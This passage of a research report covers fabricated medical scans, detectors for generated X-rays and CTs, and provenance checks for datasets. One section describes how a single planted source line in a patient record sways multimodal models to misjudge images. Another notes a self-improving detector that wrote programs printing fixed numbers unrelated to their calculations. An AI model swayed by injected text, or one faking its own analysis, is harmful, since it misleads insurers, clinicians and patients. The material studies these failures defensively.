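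Patients can also bring in false images. Someone might give a doctor an edited X-ray to get strong painkillers, or unknowingly pass on a fake from a dishonest clinic. Mangaokar and colleagues mention that clinics could use false images to bill insurers for unnecessary procedures. A surgeon would normally want new images before operating, but a doctor might well prescribe tablets based on an image and a convincing story. No documented case of treatment based on a patient's fabricated scan has turned up.

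### What ordinary care would catch

The simplest check is to compare a scan with the patient's earlier ones. If last year's CT shows a nodule and this year's shows clean lung, a radiologist should question the change, because cancers rarely vanish without treatment. A large nodule that has appeared within weeks would look more like an infection than a cancer, and the usual response is to scan again later. The check is impossible for patients with no earlier scans. An intruder with access to the archive might also alter the old scans, and Mangaokar and colleagues showed that software can make a false disease progress believably from one visit to the next. They used it to make a heart look larger in stages, which a doctor experienced with chest X-rays found plausible.

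A repeat scan exposes a false tumour unless the intruder alters the new scan as well. Repeating the scan at a different hospital, or reading the images directly at the scanner, makes a second alteration much harder. But doctors repeat scans when they have found something, so this check too works mainly against added disease.

A biopsy is the strongest test because a pathologist examines actual tissue, which changes to the image cannot affect. But it is invasive, and a negative result may not immediately rule out cancer because needles sometimes miss real tumours. A doctor who trusts the scan may want a second biopsy.

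Zhou and colleagues point out that a radiologist who knows about a patient's earlier diagnoses and scans would often notice if someone replaced an image with an entirely different one. They consider a targeted change to the patient's own image harder to catch. If a patient is coughing blood, a doctor should investigate further even when one scan looks normal, but most patients in screening have no symptoms to contradict the image.

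Ordinary care would therefore probably catch many added tumours before serious treatment, though some patients would need extra tests. It is much less likely to catch a removed tumour in time.

### No confirmed attack outside experiments

Searches found no confirmed case of someone maliciously altering a patient's scan outside an experiment. *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023) also reported "no such attack to date".

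One report would change this if it proved true. According to AI Security Wire's *Incident Report*, a hospital trust in the east of England confirmed in May 2026 that someone had manipulated chest X-rays for about six weeks, causing a diagnostic program to misclassify them. The site has no known author and does not name the trust, so this is not a confirmed case. The report also calls the incident an "adversarial attack", which often means changes too faint for a person to see, so the X-rays may not have shown a false disease.

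Criminals who attack hospitals seem to have aims other than altering scans. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that attackers hide malicious software in DICOM files to get into medical institutions and steal data, which does not require changing what the scan shows. Stolen records can be sold, and a hospital may pay to get its systems working again, whereas making money from a false tumour requires a more elaborate scheme.

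Some alterations could also have gone unnoticed. If an intruder removed a tumour from a scan and doctors found the cancer a year later, they would see healthy lung on the old scan and most likely conclude that the tumour had grown unusually fast.

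## Automated detectors of generated medical images

Radiologists miss many fabricated scans, but software can measure image features too faint to see. Several research groups have trained detectors that are more than 90% accurate on the groups' own test images. Accuracy tends to fall, sometimes almost to the level of guessing, on images from other sources.

### What a detector can measure

Image generators imitate the noise that a scanner's physics produces in real images. A detector can isolate this noise by keeping only the differences between each pixel and its neighbours, which removes most of the anatomy. In the faint residue of a generated image, neighbouring pixels may be related in unusual ways.

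Software can also break an image down into waves, from broad ones that form the large shapes to fine ones that form edges and grain. A plot of each wave's strength, called a spectrum, can reveal regular patterns that are invisible in the image. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, averaged the spectra of many CT slices. In the spectra of real slices, strength fell smoothly from broad waves to fine ones. The spectra of generated slices had streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail, and these faults differed between generators. A detector that learns one generator's streaks may therefore miss another's images.

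Errors in anatomy or in the signs of disease can also reveal a generated image. The doctors who advised Chen and colleagues on *MedForge* suggested checking whether the blood vessels in a retina are continuous and whether a disease has its usual secondary effects. For example, a large brain tumour normally pushes the surrounding tissue aside and makes it swell, so a large tumour in an undisturbed brain is suspicious. Such errors should survive compression better than faint noise does, but generators have been making fewer of them.

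### Why detectors for faces and photographs do poorly

Most research on fake images concerns faces and photographs. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) took five detectors from that research, trained them on medical images and tested them on six kinds of scan. The detectors' average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 71.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

One reason is that CT, MRI and X-ray images have no colour, so they lack many of the texture cues in a photograph. The faults in a generated scan also tend to be small and local, with no obvious meaning, unlike a misshapen ear or a hand with six fingers. Medical images also vary widely. An ultrasound image of a heart has little in common with a stained slice of bowel, so a cue that works on one may not exist in the other.

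This cannot be the whole explanation, because two earlier detectors designed for medical images did no better, at 65.1% and 67.0%. Features learned from photographs can also work well on scans. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) trained only a simple classifier on top of a general vision model that had learned from web images. The classifier flagged all 1,000 test images attributed to Cheff, a chest X-ray generator, and only 4.8% of real X-rays. How researchers adapt a detector to scans seems to matter more than the images it first learned from.

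### MedForensics and DSKI

MedForensics, a dataset by Li, Xing and colleagues, contains 116,000 images, half of them real. It covers ultrasound, endoscopy, microscope images of tissue, MRI, CT and X-rays. The fakes come from twelve medical image generators, ten of which are diffusion models. None come from GPT-image or Gemini. Most of the real images come from the same collections the generators were trained on. This makes the test fairer, because a detector gains little from recognising which collection an image belongs to.

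Their detector, DSKI (Dual-Stage Knowledge Infusing), starts from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million examples to match pictures with text. CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows but poor at fine detail. In the training stage, the researchers add small modules to CLIP's image network. One part of each module suppresses the anatomy and picks up abnormal relationships between pixels, and another examines texture with filters of three sizes. The detector compares each image with short descriptions of a real and a fake medical image, and training adjusts the modules until the correct description is the closer match.

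The testing stage adds a small reference library of 16 real and 16 fake images. The software measures how closely a new image resembles each of them and combines this with the result of the training stage:

score for "fake" = β × (total similarity to the 16 fakes) + trained classifier's score for "fake"

It calculates a score for "real" in the same way and picks the label with the higher score. The constant β sets how much weight the library gets. When a new generator appears, a user can add a few of its images to the library without retraining.

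DSKI averaged 91.6% accuracy on new images from the same twelve generators. It reached 86.0% without the library, so most of its advantage over the older detectors came from the added modules. It did best on ultrasound, at 98.9%, and worst on X-rays, at 83.4%. The weakness on X-rays matters because general-purpose generators seem to imitate them better than most other scans.

DSKI also beat three medical specialists, each of whom judged 50 real and 50 fake images of each type in their field. A radiologist scored 72.3% on ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-rays, against 89.8% for DSKI. A pathologist scored 74.1% on tissue images, against 95.8%, and a gastroenterologist scored 68.5% on endoscopy, against 92.0%. This is weak evidence about doctors in general because there was only one from each specialty. The images were also only 256 by 256 pixels, much less detailed than doctors normally see, and DSKI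 had trained on thousands of fakes from the same generators.

DSKI was tested on only one unseen generator, using 1,000 fake and 1,000 real wide-angle photographs of the retina, a kind of image not included in MedForensics. It was 86.6% accurate, and adding a few examples to its library raised this by 2.1 percentage points.

### CTForensics

Li, Tan and colleagues designed CTForensics, a dataset of 75,990 CT slices, mainly to test how well a detector works on generators it was not trained on. Half of the 46,000 training images are real, and half come from one generator, a GAN called HA-GAN. The other 29,990 images test the detector on HA-GAN and nine other generators, including CT-GAN, which Mirsky and colleagues built to add and remove lung cancers in scans. None of the images come from GPT-image or Gemini.

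The detector, ESF-CTFD, first uses a wavelet transform to separate an image into a coarse version and layers of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. It strengthens the detail and subtracts each pixel from its neighbours, so that small jumps in grey stand out. It does this at three resolutions, combines the results and then analyses frequencies across the whole image. Removing the two main parts of the frequency analysis lowered average accuracy from 96.0% to 82.0%.

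ESF-CTFD was 100% accurate on images from HA-GAN, the generator it had trained on. Its accuracy on the nine others ranged from 80.8% to 100% and averaged about 95.6%. It was least accurate on MedSyn, which makes CT scans from text (80.8%), CT-GAN (89.8%), and slices altered with Stable Diffusion (91.1%).

On all three, however, the detector almost always scored fakes higher than real slices. Its average precision, which measures ranking without relying on a single threshold, was at least 99.8% for every generator. The errors arose because the researchers used the same threshold throughout, although the scores for some generators had shifted. A better threshold could fix nearly all of them, but a user would need labelled examples from the new generator to set it.

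ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, failed to transfer to some generators. It was 99.98% accurate on HA-GAN but exactly 50% accurate on four of the others, no better than chance. Yet it scored 100% on MedSyn, the hardest generator for ESF-CTFD. How hard a generator is to detect depends on the detector, so a good result on several unseen generators does not guarantee a good result on the next.

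The dataset may overstate every detector's performance because all its real slices come from a single collection, CT-RATE, while the slices altered with CT-GAN and Stable Diffusion come from another research team's test set. Only a small part of each altered slice is fake. A detector could classify some of these slices correctly by recognising that they did not come from CT-RATE, without detecting the tumour.

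### MedForge

Of the three datasets, only the one used in *MedForge* includes images from general-purpose generators by OpenAI and Google, GPT-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana). Chen and colleagues used ten image-editing models to alter X-rays, MRI slices and retina photographs, producing 30,000 images with a disease added and 30,000 with one removed. They combined these with 30,000 real images.

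The detector, MedForge-Reasoner, is a multimodal model that first draws a box around the suspicious area, then describes the evidence, and finally gives its answer. This order is meant to make invented explanations less likely, because a model that answers first can easily produce a plausible justification citing faults that are not in the image.

To get examples for training, the researchers subtracted each original image from its edited version, which showed where the pixels had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote an explanation for each image from these locations and the doctors' guidelines. After MedForge-Reasoner had learned from 50,000 examples, a further stage of training on 10,000 images rewarded it for correct answers, for following the required format, and for finding the edit:

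coverage = edited area inside the predicted box / total edited area

A box around the whole image would get a perfect coverage score. The detector did not generally get its score this way, but its boxes were rough. The median overlap between its box and the true box was only 25% of the total area the two covered. A doctor could use such a box to decide where to look, but not to tell exactly which part of the image was forged.

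On 30,000 test images, MedForge-Reasoner was 99.2% accurate. It missed 140 of 20,000 fakes and wrongly flagged 89 of 10,000 real images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2% when given instructions on what to look for. MedForge-Reasoner's explanations did not improve its accuracy, since a version that answered only "real" or "fake" scored 99.4%. They are useful because a person can check them. Two trained annotators gave the explanations an average score of 72.7% and scored those of two general-purpose Qwen models slightly higher, although MedForge-Reasoner scored highest for not inventing visual details.

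The researchers then retrained the detector without images from GPT-Image, Nano Banana and two versions of Stable Diffusion. Accuracy fell to 93.9%, but this understates the difficulty of detecting fakes from unfamiliar editors because the test still included the six familiar ones. The detector caught about 94.5% of all fakes. If it kept catching 99.2% of fakes from the familiar editors, it caught only about 87% from the four new ones. Its false-alarm rate on the same real images also rose from under 1% to about 7%. Training on more generators apparently also helps a detector learn what real scans look like.

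MedForge-Reasoner's accuracy on four outside datasets ranged from 90.7% to 99.6%. Two of these datasets contained only fakes, so the researchers added real chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, which had also supplied their training X-rays. These two tests therefore provide little evidence about the false alarm rate at an unfamiliar hospital.

### When the same detector was tested again

Two of the same researchers later reported much worse results in *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026). They tested the finished detector on 2,000 undistorted images, half of them real. It still caught about 99% of the fakes but correctly classified only 53.8% of the real images, for an overall accuracy of 76.5%. On a set of 200 images, it correctly classified 60% of the real ones.

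Chen and Feng present this as the difference between a benchmark and real deployment. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the 2,000 images came from the same held-out part of the dataset on which the first paper reported 99.2%, and the ten editors were also the same. Something else must have changed, perhaps how the researchers prepared the images or ran the model.

An independent test supports the lower figure. When Shahriyar and colleagues gave MedForge-Reasoner 300 real chest X-rays from another collection, it classified 178 of them (59%) as fake. It also classified as real 127 of 300 X-rays attributed to Cheff and 50 of 300 from SynthCheX, a public collection of generated chest X-rays. On the real X-rays and the Cheff images together, it did slightly worse than guessing. The detector was trained to find local edits, while the fakes in this test were wholly generated,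 which partly explains the missed fakes but not the false alarms.

Chen and Feng tried to fix the false alarms without retraining the model. In each of 20 rounds, the detector received 40 labelled images and reviewed its own mistakes. It then proposed small programs to measure image features and written reminders for itself. A change stayed only if it did not noticeably reduce accuracy on separate images.

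The best version raised accuracy on the 2,000 images from 76.5% to 87.9%. It accepted 89.3% of the real images and caught 86.4% of the fakes, with far fewer false alarms than before but some loss of sensitivity. Many of the programs it wrote were useless. About a quarter printed fixed numbers unrelated to their calculations, and one labelled every image a forgery, citing the angles of the ribs.

The improvement also varied with the images used for learning. When Chen and Feng repeated the best version with different images, its accuracy on the 200-image set was 81.5% instead of 86.5%. The unimproved detector scored 79.5%. An insurer or hospital copying the method would need a steady supply of scans already known to be real or fake.

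### Generators the detector has not seen

Detectors of AI images generally transfer poorly to new generators. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that even very large training sets cover too little of what generators can produce. They adjusted a generator to make realistic images that were hard for their detector to classify, then trained the detector on those images. This improved results on unseen generators, but their work did not concern medical images.

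The table compares the medical detectors' accuracy on the two kinds of generator.

| Detector | Seen generators | Unseen generators | GPT-Image or Gemini images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSKI | 91.6% | 86.6% (one generator) | No |
| ESF-CTFD | 100% (one generator) | 80.8% to 100% (nine generators) | No |
| MedForge-Reasoner, original test | 99.2% | 93.9% (seen editors also in the test) | Yes |
| MedForge-Reasoner, later test | 76.5% | 77.0% | Yes |
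| MedForge-Reasoner after self-improvement | 87.9% | 88.0% | Yes |

Chen and Feng describe the detector's 77.0% as a decline on unseen generators, but it scored 79.5% on a comparable set from familiar ones, and with 200 images in each set, chance could easily account for the gap. The "unseen" fakes came from a combination of editor and scan type that the researchers had kept out of their main test set, which is not the same as testing on a newly released model. False alarms on real images were probably the larger problem in both sets.

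Shahriyar and colleagues offer a cleaner test using two generators of chest X-rays. A classifier trained on Cheff images but none from SynthCheX caught 93.5% of 5,000 SynthCheX images. A version trained only on SynthCheX caught 88.6% of the Cheff images. A version trained on both caught every fake, but that result doesn't test whether it can detect images from a new generator.

These results are encouraging because they show that a detector can learn something that different generators have in common. They are less helpful for judging a picture made with the latest ChatGPT or Gemini. The consumer images in *MedForge* come from older models than gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, which Wang and colleagues used to make edited X-rays that radiologists usually missed. None of the detectors described here has a reported score on images from either of these newer models.

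### How a written record can sway the answer

An insurer might prefer to give a multimodal model the whole claim and ask whether the scan is real. Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026) show in *Text Over Image* why this is risky. They tested 17 multimodal models, including GPT-5 and several versions of Gemini, on chest X-rays of adults and children and on close-up photographs of skin. They used 1,200 real images and made a fake from each with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Two clinicians checked the fakes for plausibility.

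The models judged each image under three conditions: alone, with a basic record of the patient and diagnosis, and with the same record plus one line about the image's source. Because the image never changed, any systematic change in the answers had to come from the text.

When the extra line stated that an AI tool had edited the image, average accuracy on real images fell by 61.1 percentage points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, correctly accepted 97.6% of the real adult X-rays with the basic record but none with the extra line. A vaguer line about AI preprocessing also lowered accuracy, but by less. These errors could hurt honest patients, because some hospitals use AI software to reduce noise in genuine scans.

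A false claimant would more likely write that the image came from a hospital, a line that a forger can easily add to any document. Many models caught few of the fakes even without this line, so adding it could not lower their scores much. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, caught 19% of the fake children's X-rays with the basic record and 12% with the hospital line. But among the fakes that models had caught, the hospital line changed an average of 46% to 75% of the answers to "real", depending on the set of images.

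The AI label raised the models' sensitivity to fakes by about 60 percentage points. The models were evidently reading the label, since they had missed most of the same images without it. Tests can therefore overstate a chatbot's ability to detect fakes if the files' names or records reveal the answer.

Telling MedGemma-27B to ignore the source line corrected only 17% of its answers on the adult X-rays where the AI line had misled it. A four-step method from Chiu and colleagues corrected 99.2% of the same cases. First, another model looks for suspicious fields in the record. The software then replaces those fields with "Unknown" to see whether the answer changes. Next, the detector judges the image alone, and finally fixed rules choose the answer.

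Showing MedGemma-27B the image without any record corrected 91.8% of the misled cases, so most of the improvement came from hiding the text. These cases all appear to have been real images, and a model that calls almost everything real will get those right. The fix removes a bad influence but does not make the model better at recognising a fake. An insurer would do better to give the detector only the image.

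### A compressed picture from a claimant

A claimant's picture differs from a benchmark image in several ways, and the insurer does not know which generator might have made it, which hospital's machine took the original, or how many times someone has resized and saved the file. JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, where detectors find much of their evidence. It also processes the image in small blocks, which can leave a regular pattern that a detector might mistake for a generator's.

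Chen and Feng came closest to testing this situation when they simulated shrinking an image, printing and scanning it, and capturing it from a screen. MedForge-Reasoner's accuracy on 2,000 such images was 59.0%. It still detected about 96% of the fakes, but only because it labeled most images fake, including 78% of the real ones.

After self-improvement, accuracy rose to 70.5%, and the detector wrongly flagged 41% of real images. If an insurer received 10,000 X-rays, 100 of them fake, the detector would flag about 4,100 genuine ones. The simulated copies were also easier to classify than images from a real claim in one respect, because the underlying images came from the dataset the detector had learned from.

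ESF-CTFD was much more robust. Its accuracy fell by an average of only 0.99 percentage points across tests with blur, cropping, JPEG compression, added noise and all four together. But each distortion had only a 50% chance of being applied to an image, so about half the images in most of the tests were unaltered. The detector had also trained on blurred and compressed images, but not on noisy ones. Noise lowered its accuracy by 2.6 points, and the drop might have been about five points if every image had been noisy. Li, Xing and colleagues report no such test for DSKI.

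Training on compressed images probably helps, and a detector for insurers should include it. But Shahriyar and colleagues found that routine compression and a change of hospital could each make a good classifier reject most genuine X-rays. In their review, Baydili and colleagues treat detection as one of several safeguards and note that evidence from real-world use is still limited.

An insurer should therefore not expect a detector to match its benchmark score on a claimant's JPG. Before using a detector, the insurer could at least take scans that hospitals have confirmed as genuine, convert them to the kind of file that claimants send, and measure how often the detector flags them as fake. This test requires no fakes and would have exposed the worst failures described here. Measuring how many forgeries the detector catches is harder, because the insurer would need convincing fakes from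 current generators and would have to repeat the test whenever a new generator appeared.

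## Generated X-rays submitted to a research dataset

Like insurers, researchers who collect X-rays from many contributors may receive files from strangers who say they show a patient. In October 2026, Shahriyar and colleagues simulated such submissions with generated chest X-rays and screened them with two automated checks. Together, the checks stopped 97% of the fakes from one generator and all of those from another, but they also rejected more than a quarter of the real X-rays. The main classifier flagged at least half of the genuine images as fake when they were lightly compressed or came from a different hospital.

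The paper describes a laboratory simulation and reports no case of anyone doing this to a real dataset. But medical research already has trouble with data of unknown origin. The journal *Scientific Reports* retracted two papers because they relied on public datasets whose "provenance and validity cannot be confirmed", according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026). One of these datasets was a table of health details, such as smoking status and body mass index, for predicting strokes. In July 2026 another group still justified using it because it was "widely adopted". The dataset held no scans, and the stated complaint was about its origin, not AI, but generated X-rays could spread in the same way.

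### When a generated image becomes false evidence

Shahriyar and colleagues define synthetic evidence as a generated item that someone offers in support of a claim about the real world, without the backing the claim needs. For an X-ray, the claim is that a machine scanned a patient. Whether an image counts as synthetic evidence therefore depends on its pixels, how the contributor describes it and what they offer it for. A generated X-ray is harmless if the contributor declares it as extra training material, but the same file is synthetic evidence if they say it records an examination.

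Even a perfect detector would therefore not be enough to screen submissions. It would flag generated X-rays whether or not the contributor had declared them. It would also pass a real X-ray that a contributor had attributed to the wrong patient or hospital, which can damage a study just as badly.

Two of the same researchers had defined "synthetic evidence" differently a few months earlier. In *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, Arthur and Schwartz (2026) used it only for generated material meant for a machine, such as a model in training, and called material meant for people "synthetic media". Under that definition, a forged X-ray sent to a claims handler would not be synthetic evidence. The October definition is more useful because it depends on the false claim, regardless of who or what receives it.

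The earlier paper also describes how an image can become false evidence without anyone lying. Arthur and Schwartz use the term "ground truth drift" for cases where someone reuses a generated image without checking where it came from, and the image then passes for a real one. Their example is a dataset of openly artificial chest X-rays from 2021, many of which are labelled "no finding". The label means only that none of 14 listed conditions is present, but a later user could easily read it as "healthy". One image with this label has branching threads across the chest where the lungs and heart should be.

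### The simulated submission

The submitter in the experiment has a pool of ready-made fakes and sends up to 20 of them to a repository, claiming that each shows a real patient. The repository then has to settle three questions:

- **Quality:** is this a usable chest X-ray?
- **Predicted origin:** do the pixels look generated to a classifier?
- **Claim support:** does an independent record show that the examination took place?

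A classifier can label an image as real even if no examination produced it. In the experiment, none of the fakes had a supporting record, so the researchers could measure how many the repository would accept if it checked only the pixels.

The real test images were 2,297 chest X-rays, each from a different patient, from a public collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The fakes came from two medical image generators. A thousand came from an old archive attributed to Cheff, a diffusion model built to make chest X-rays from radiology reports (Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues, 2023, *Cascaded Latent Diffusion Models for High-Resolution Chest X-ray Synthesis*). The other 5,000 came from SynthCheX, made with Sana, a small model designed for ordinary pictures. *CheXGenBench* (Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) retrained Sana on 237,388 real chest X-rays and compared it with 10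 other generators, and Sana did best overall.

The experiment included no images from ChatGPT or Gemini, so its detection rates are a poor guide to what would happen if someone submitted X-rays generated by either.

### The quality check

MedGemma 1.5, a multimodal medical model from Google, rated the quality of the images. To pass, an image had to be a recognisable chest X-ray, score at least 3 out of 4 for how clearly it showed the anatomy, and score no more than 1 out of 4 for visible faults. MedGemma passed 74.7% of the real X-rays, 66.8% of the Cheff images and 53.1% of the SynthCheX images.

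The check rejected all 60 test patterns that were not X-rays, such as noise and blank fields, but it was much worse at telling clean images from damaged copies. Shahriyar and colleagues gave it 1,800 pairs, each an image and a deliberately blurred, shrunken or noisy copy. MedGemma rated the clean image higher in only 650 pairs and the damaged copy higher in 426. Most of the rest were ties.

More seriously, the check favoured healthy patients, passing 83.4% of the real X-rays labelled "no finding" but only 55.1% of those with a finding. This may be partly because very sick patients are often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, usually from front to back. MedGemma passed 47.5% of front-to-back images, against 83.1% of back-to-front ones. Keeping out some fakes does not justify a check that would leave a repository's dataset with too few sick people.

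### The origin classifier and its calibration

The origin classifier is the simple detector mentioned above, built on Meta's general vision model DINOv3. DINOv3 turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a statistical model converts these into a score for how suspicious the image is. The researchers trained the statistical model on 1,500 real X-rays and 1,500 Cheff images, but no SynthCheX images.

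A suspicion score means little on its own. To choose a threshold, the researchers scored another 3,000 real NIH X-rays, the calibration set, and compared each new image with them:

p = (1 + number of real calibration images at least as suspicious) / (n + 1)

Here *n* is the size of the calibration set. If 89 of the 3,000 real images are at least as suspicious as the new one, p is 90 / 3,001, or about 0.03. The repository flags every image with a p of 0.05 or less, so it flags this one. If 400 were at least as suspicious, p would be about 0.13 and the image would pass.

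If the new image is real and comes from the same kind of source as the 3,000 calibration images, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 3,001, so its chance of being in the most suspicious 5% is at most 5%. The method requires no fake images and no assumption about how the scores are distributed. The probability that the image is real also depends on how common fakes are and how they score, which the formula doesn't include, so p should not be read as that probability.

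*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee behind this formula holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A repository with an unlucky set could have a higher false-alarm rate indefinitely. With 3,000 images this is a minor worry, because the true rate will usually be between about 4% and 6%. The assumption that new images resemble the calibration images matters far more.

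Chen and Feng used a related idea to handle the unreliable programs that MedForge-Reasoner wrote for itself. They converted each program's reading into its rank among the readings for known real images and among those for known fakes. This was the most reliable improvement they found in their study.

### What got through

The classifier's good results on clean images, such as flagging 4,677 of the 5,000 SynthCheX images, came at the 5% level. At a stricter level, it raises considerably fewer false alarms but misses more fakes.

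| Level | Real X-rays flagged | SynthCheX images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 93.5% |
| 10% | 8.7% | 95.6% |

If 1% of the images sent to a repository were fakes like these, about 16% of the images it flagged at the 5% level would be fake, compared with about 44% at the 1% level. A repository that expects few fakes should probably use the 1% level.

The classifier missed 323 SynthCheX images at the 5% level. Of these, 152 also passed the quality check and would have entered the dataset as patient records. The quality check rejected the other 171, but it also rejected 552 real X-rays that the classifier had accepted. Together, the two checks rejected 28.8% of the 2,297 real images, leaving 1,635.

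The classifier may also have been detecting more than signs of generation. For comparison, Shahriyar and colleagues built a crude classifier from six simple measurements, such as average brightness and the amount of fine detail. It caught 55.6% of the SynthCheX images and wrongly flagged only 2.2% of the real ones, so the collections evidently differ in ways that have little to do with anatomy. Sana was also trained on X-rays from a different institution than the NIH ones, so some of its images may have been flagged because they resembled another hospital's. The researchers acknowledge that their classifiers may rely on such shortcuts. A fairer test would include real X-rays from the collection used to train Sana.

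### Choosing the best-looking fakes

A dishonest contributor would choose which images to send, so Shahriyar and colleagues had another multimodal model, Qwen3.8-27B, rate 1,000 fakes and pick the 20 best. This simulated contributor had no information about the repository's models, thresholds or decisions.

Selecting images by quality raised the number that passed MedGemma's quality check from 12 to 19 of 20 for Cheff and from 8 to 17 of 20 for SynthCheX, but it did not help images pass both checks. None of the chosen Cheff images passed both. For SynthCheX, two of 20 passed both with random selection, one with selection by quality, and two when Qwen also rated how much each image looked like a real X-ray. With a larger pool of 5,000 images, one of 20 passed both with either of Qwen's methods.

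This seems to be because an image's visual quality is nearly unrelated to the classifier's suspicion score. Even among SynthCheX images with a perfect quality score, suspicion scores covered almost the whole range. Still, with only 20 images per batch, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, since one success in 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%. The experiment also didn't test a submitter who learns from the repository's earlier decisions.

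A repository could do better by judging each batch as a whole. Among 20 real X-rays similar to the calibration set, the classifier should flag about one. Among 20 SynthCheX images, it would flag about 19, and the repository should not accept the remaining one either. Bates and colleagues show that combining the p-values requires care because they all depend on the same calibration images. If a batch were three times the size of the calibration set, one standard method would wrongly reject about 20% of genuine batches instead of the intended 5%. With 20 images and a calibration set of 3,000, this problem is negligible. A greater risk is that a genuine batch from an unfamiliar hospital can also look suspicious.

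### Compression

All the results so far come from images that the researchers had prepared in the same way. They also processed 1,000 images from each collection in 12 other ways, including JPEG compression and shrinking. At JPEG quality 75, a common setting, the AUROC for telling SynthCheX images from real ones fell from 0.987 to 0.841.

Compression can shift all of a detector's scores while fakes still score higher than real images. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same, and a new threshold fixes the classifier. ESF-CTFD, the CT detector, had this problem with some unfamiliar generators. Compression can also reduce separation, so that real images and fakes get similar scores. A new threshold can't fix that, because any threshold that catches most of the fakes also flags many real images.

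To tell these apart, Shahriyar and colleagues first kept the original threshold, then set a new one using real calibration images processed in the same way. They also trained another version of the classifier on processed images. Each table cell gives the share of real X-rays flagged, then the share of SynthCheX images flagged.

| Processing | Original threshold | New threshold | Retrained, new threshold |
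|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% / 95.4% | 4.5% / 95.4% | 4.3% / 94.0% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 50.3% / 98.8% | 3.6% / 90.7% | 3.7% / 93.7% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 82.0% / 98.7% | 6.5% / 48.6% | 4.1% / 90.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 95.0% / 99.8% | 6.8% / 35.5% | 5.2% / 84.5% |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels, then enlarged | 80.7% / 97.8% | 11.7% / 59.5% | 4.8% / 88.6% |

Compression at quality 95 is so light that a person would rarely notice it, yet with the original threshold the classifier flagged half of the real X-rays. A new threshold restored the false-alarm rate and still caught 90.7% of the fakes, so the problem was mostly that the original threshold no longer fit. At quality 75, a new threshold again fixed the false alarms, but the classifier then missed more than half of the fakes. It had caught 98.7% of them with the original threshold only because it was flagging nearly every image.

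Retraining recovered most of the lost separation. It also worked at quality 50, although the training images included only quality 75. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but the new thresholds depend on the repository knowing how each image was processed and having calibration images to match, and a contributor's file may have passed through several programs. When the researchers instead set one threshold for a mixture of five kinds of processing, which included quality 75 but not quality 50, the retrained classifier flagged 7.6% of real images at quality 75 and 61.4% at quality 50.

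### X-rays from another hospital

The researchers also ran the classifier on 957 real chest X-rays from Open-I, a public collection from Indiana University. They prepared the images in the usual way and kept the threshold from the NIH images. The classifier flagged 568 of them, or 59.4%, although the threshold was meant to flag 5%. This does not contradict the formula's guarantee, which does not cover images from a different source.

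Open-I contains no fakes, so this test cannot show whether the threshold had shifted or the classifier could no longer separate real X-rays from generated ones. Retraining on compressed and resized images barely helped, leaving the false-alarm rate at 51.5%.

Another version of the classifier used the part of MedGemma that processes images instead of DINOv3. The two versions performed almost equally well on the NIH and SynthCheX images, with AUROCs of 0.989 and 0.985. That test did not reveal how much they would differ on Open-I, where the MedGemma version flagged 15.9% of images, far fewer than the DINOv3 version but still three times the intended rate. Like the DINOv3 version, it flagged real images more often when they showed a finding. Among the real NIH images, it flagged 9.8% of those with a finding and 2.4% of those without.

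Calibrating separately for each hospital works for those that have contributed for years, but the repository needs a few hundred X-rays that it knows to be genuine before it can judge a hospital's submissions. For a new contributor, somebody has to vouch for the first batch by other means.

### A registry of sources

Shahriyar and colleagues propose a registry that stores three separate entries for each image: the quality result, the predicted origin and whether support for the contributor's claim is verified, unsupported or unknown. It also records whether the contributor offers the image as a patient record or as declared artificial material. Because the entries are separate, a low suspicion score cannot be recorded as a statement that an examination took place.

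The researchers tested the registry on eight X-rays, using 24 combinations of image, claim and purpose. When admission depended only on the registry, it rejected every unsupported claim of a real examination and accepted artificial images that the contributor had declared for training. After the researchers added the two pixel checks, only two of the four verified real examinations still got in. The sample is tiny, and the main result was almost guaranteed because the researchers had specified in the registry which claims had records. The trial shows that the software follows its rules, but it doesn't show whether the software would keep fakes out of a working repository.

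The test of copying between repositories is more informative because it addresses ground truth drift directly. One import program accepted whatever claim came with an image, even when the verification details had been lost, and so recorded unverified images as trusted. A stricter program calculated each file's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compared it with the registered one. If the verification was missing or did not match, the program left the image's status as unknown.

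The hard part is getting trustworthy records. The registry can check a digital signature on a record, but the researchers did not connect it to a hospital's PACS or to scanners that sign their own images. "Verified" status will be rare until hospitals supply trustworthy records. Research datasets also normally remove patients' identities, so a hospital would need a way to confirm an examination without revealing whose it was. A dishonest hospital could also issue a false record, just as the hospital in Gwangju issued false certificates.

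Old images are an even bigger problem, because most of the X-rays that researchers use today are in public collections with no individual record of each examination. Even the NIH images in this experiment would not qualify as verified by their label alone. A repository that accepts only verified images would have to exclude most of these X-rays, while one that also accepts images of unknown status would have to rely on pixel checks or trust the contributor. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old collections, mark their images as unknown, and require records for new submissions, especially for images that researchers use to test diagnostic software.

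## Diagnostic models trained on synthetic images

A generated X-ray in a dataset's training images changes what a diagnostic program learns, while one in the test images distorts only the program's score.

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, diagnostic models usually lost accuracy when synthetic images replaced real ones in their training data. They often gained accuracy when developers added synthetic images to the full set of real ones and knew which images were synthetic.

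### Replacing real images

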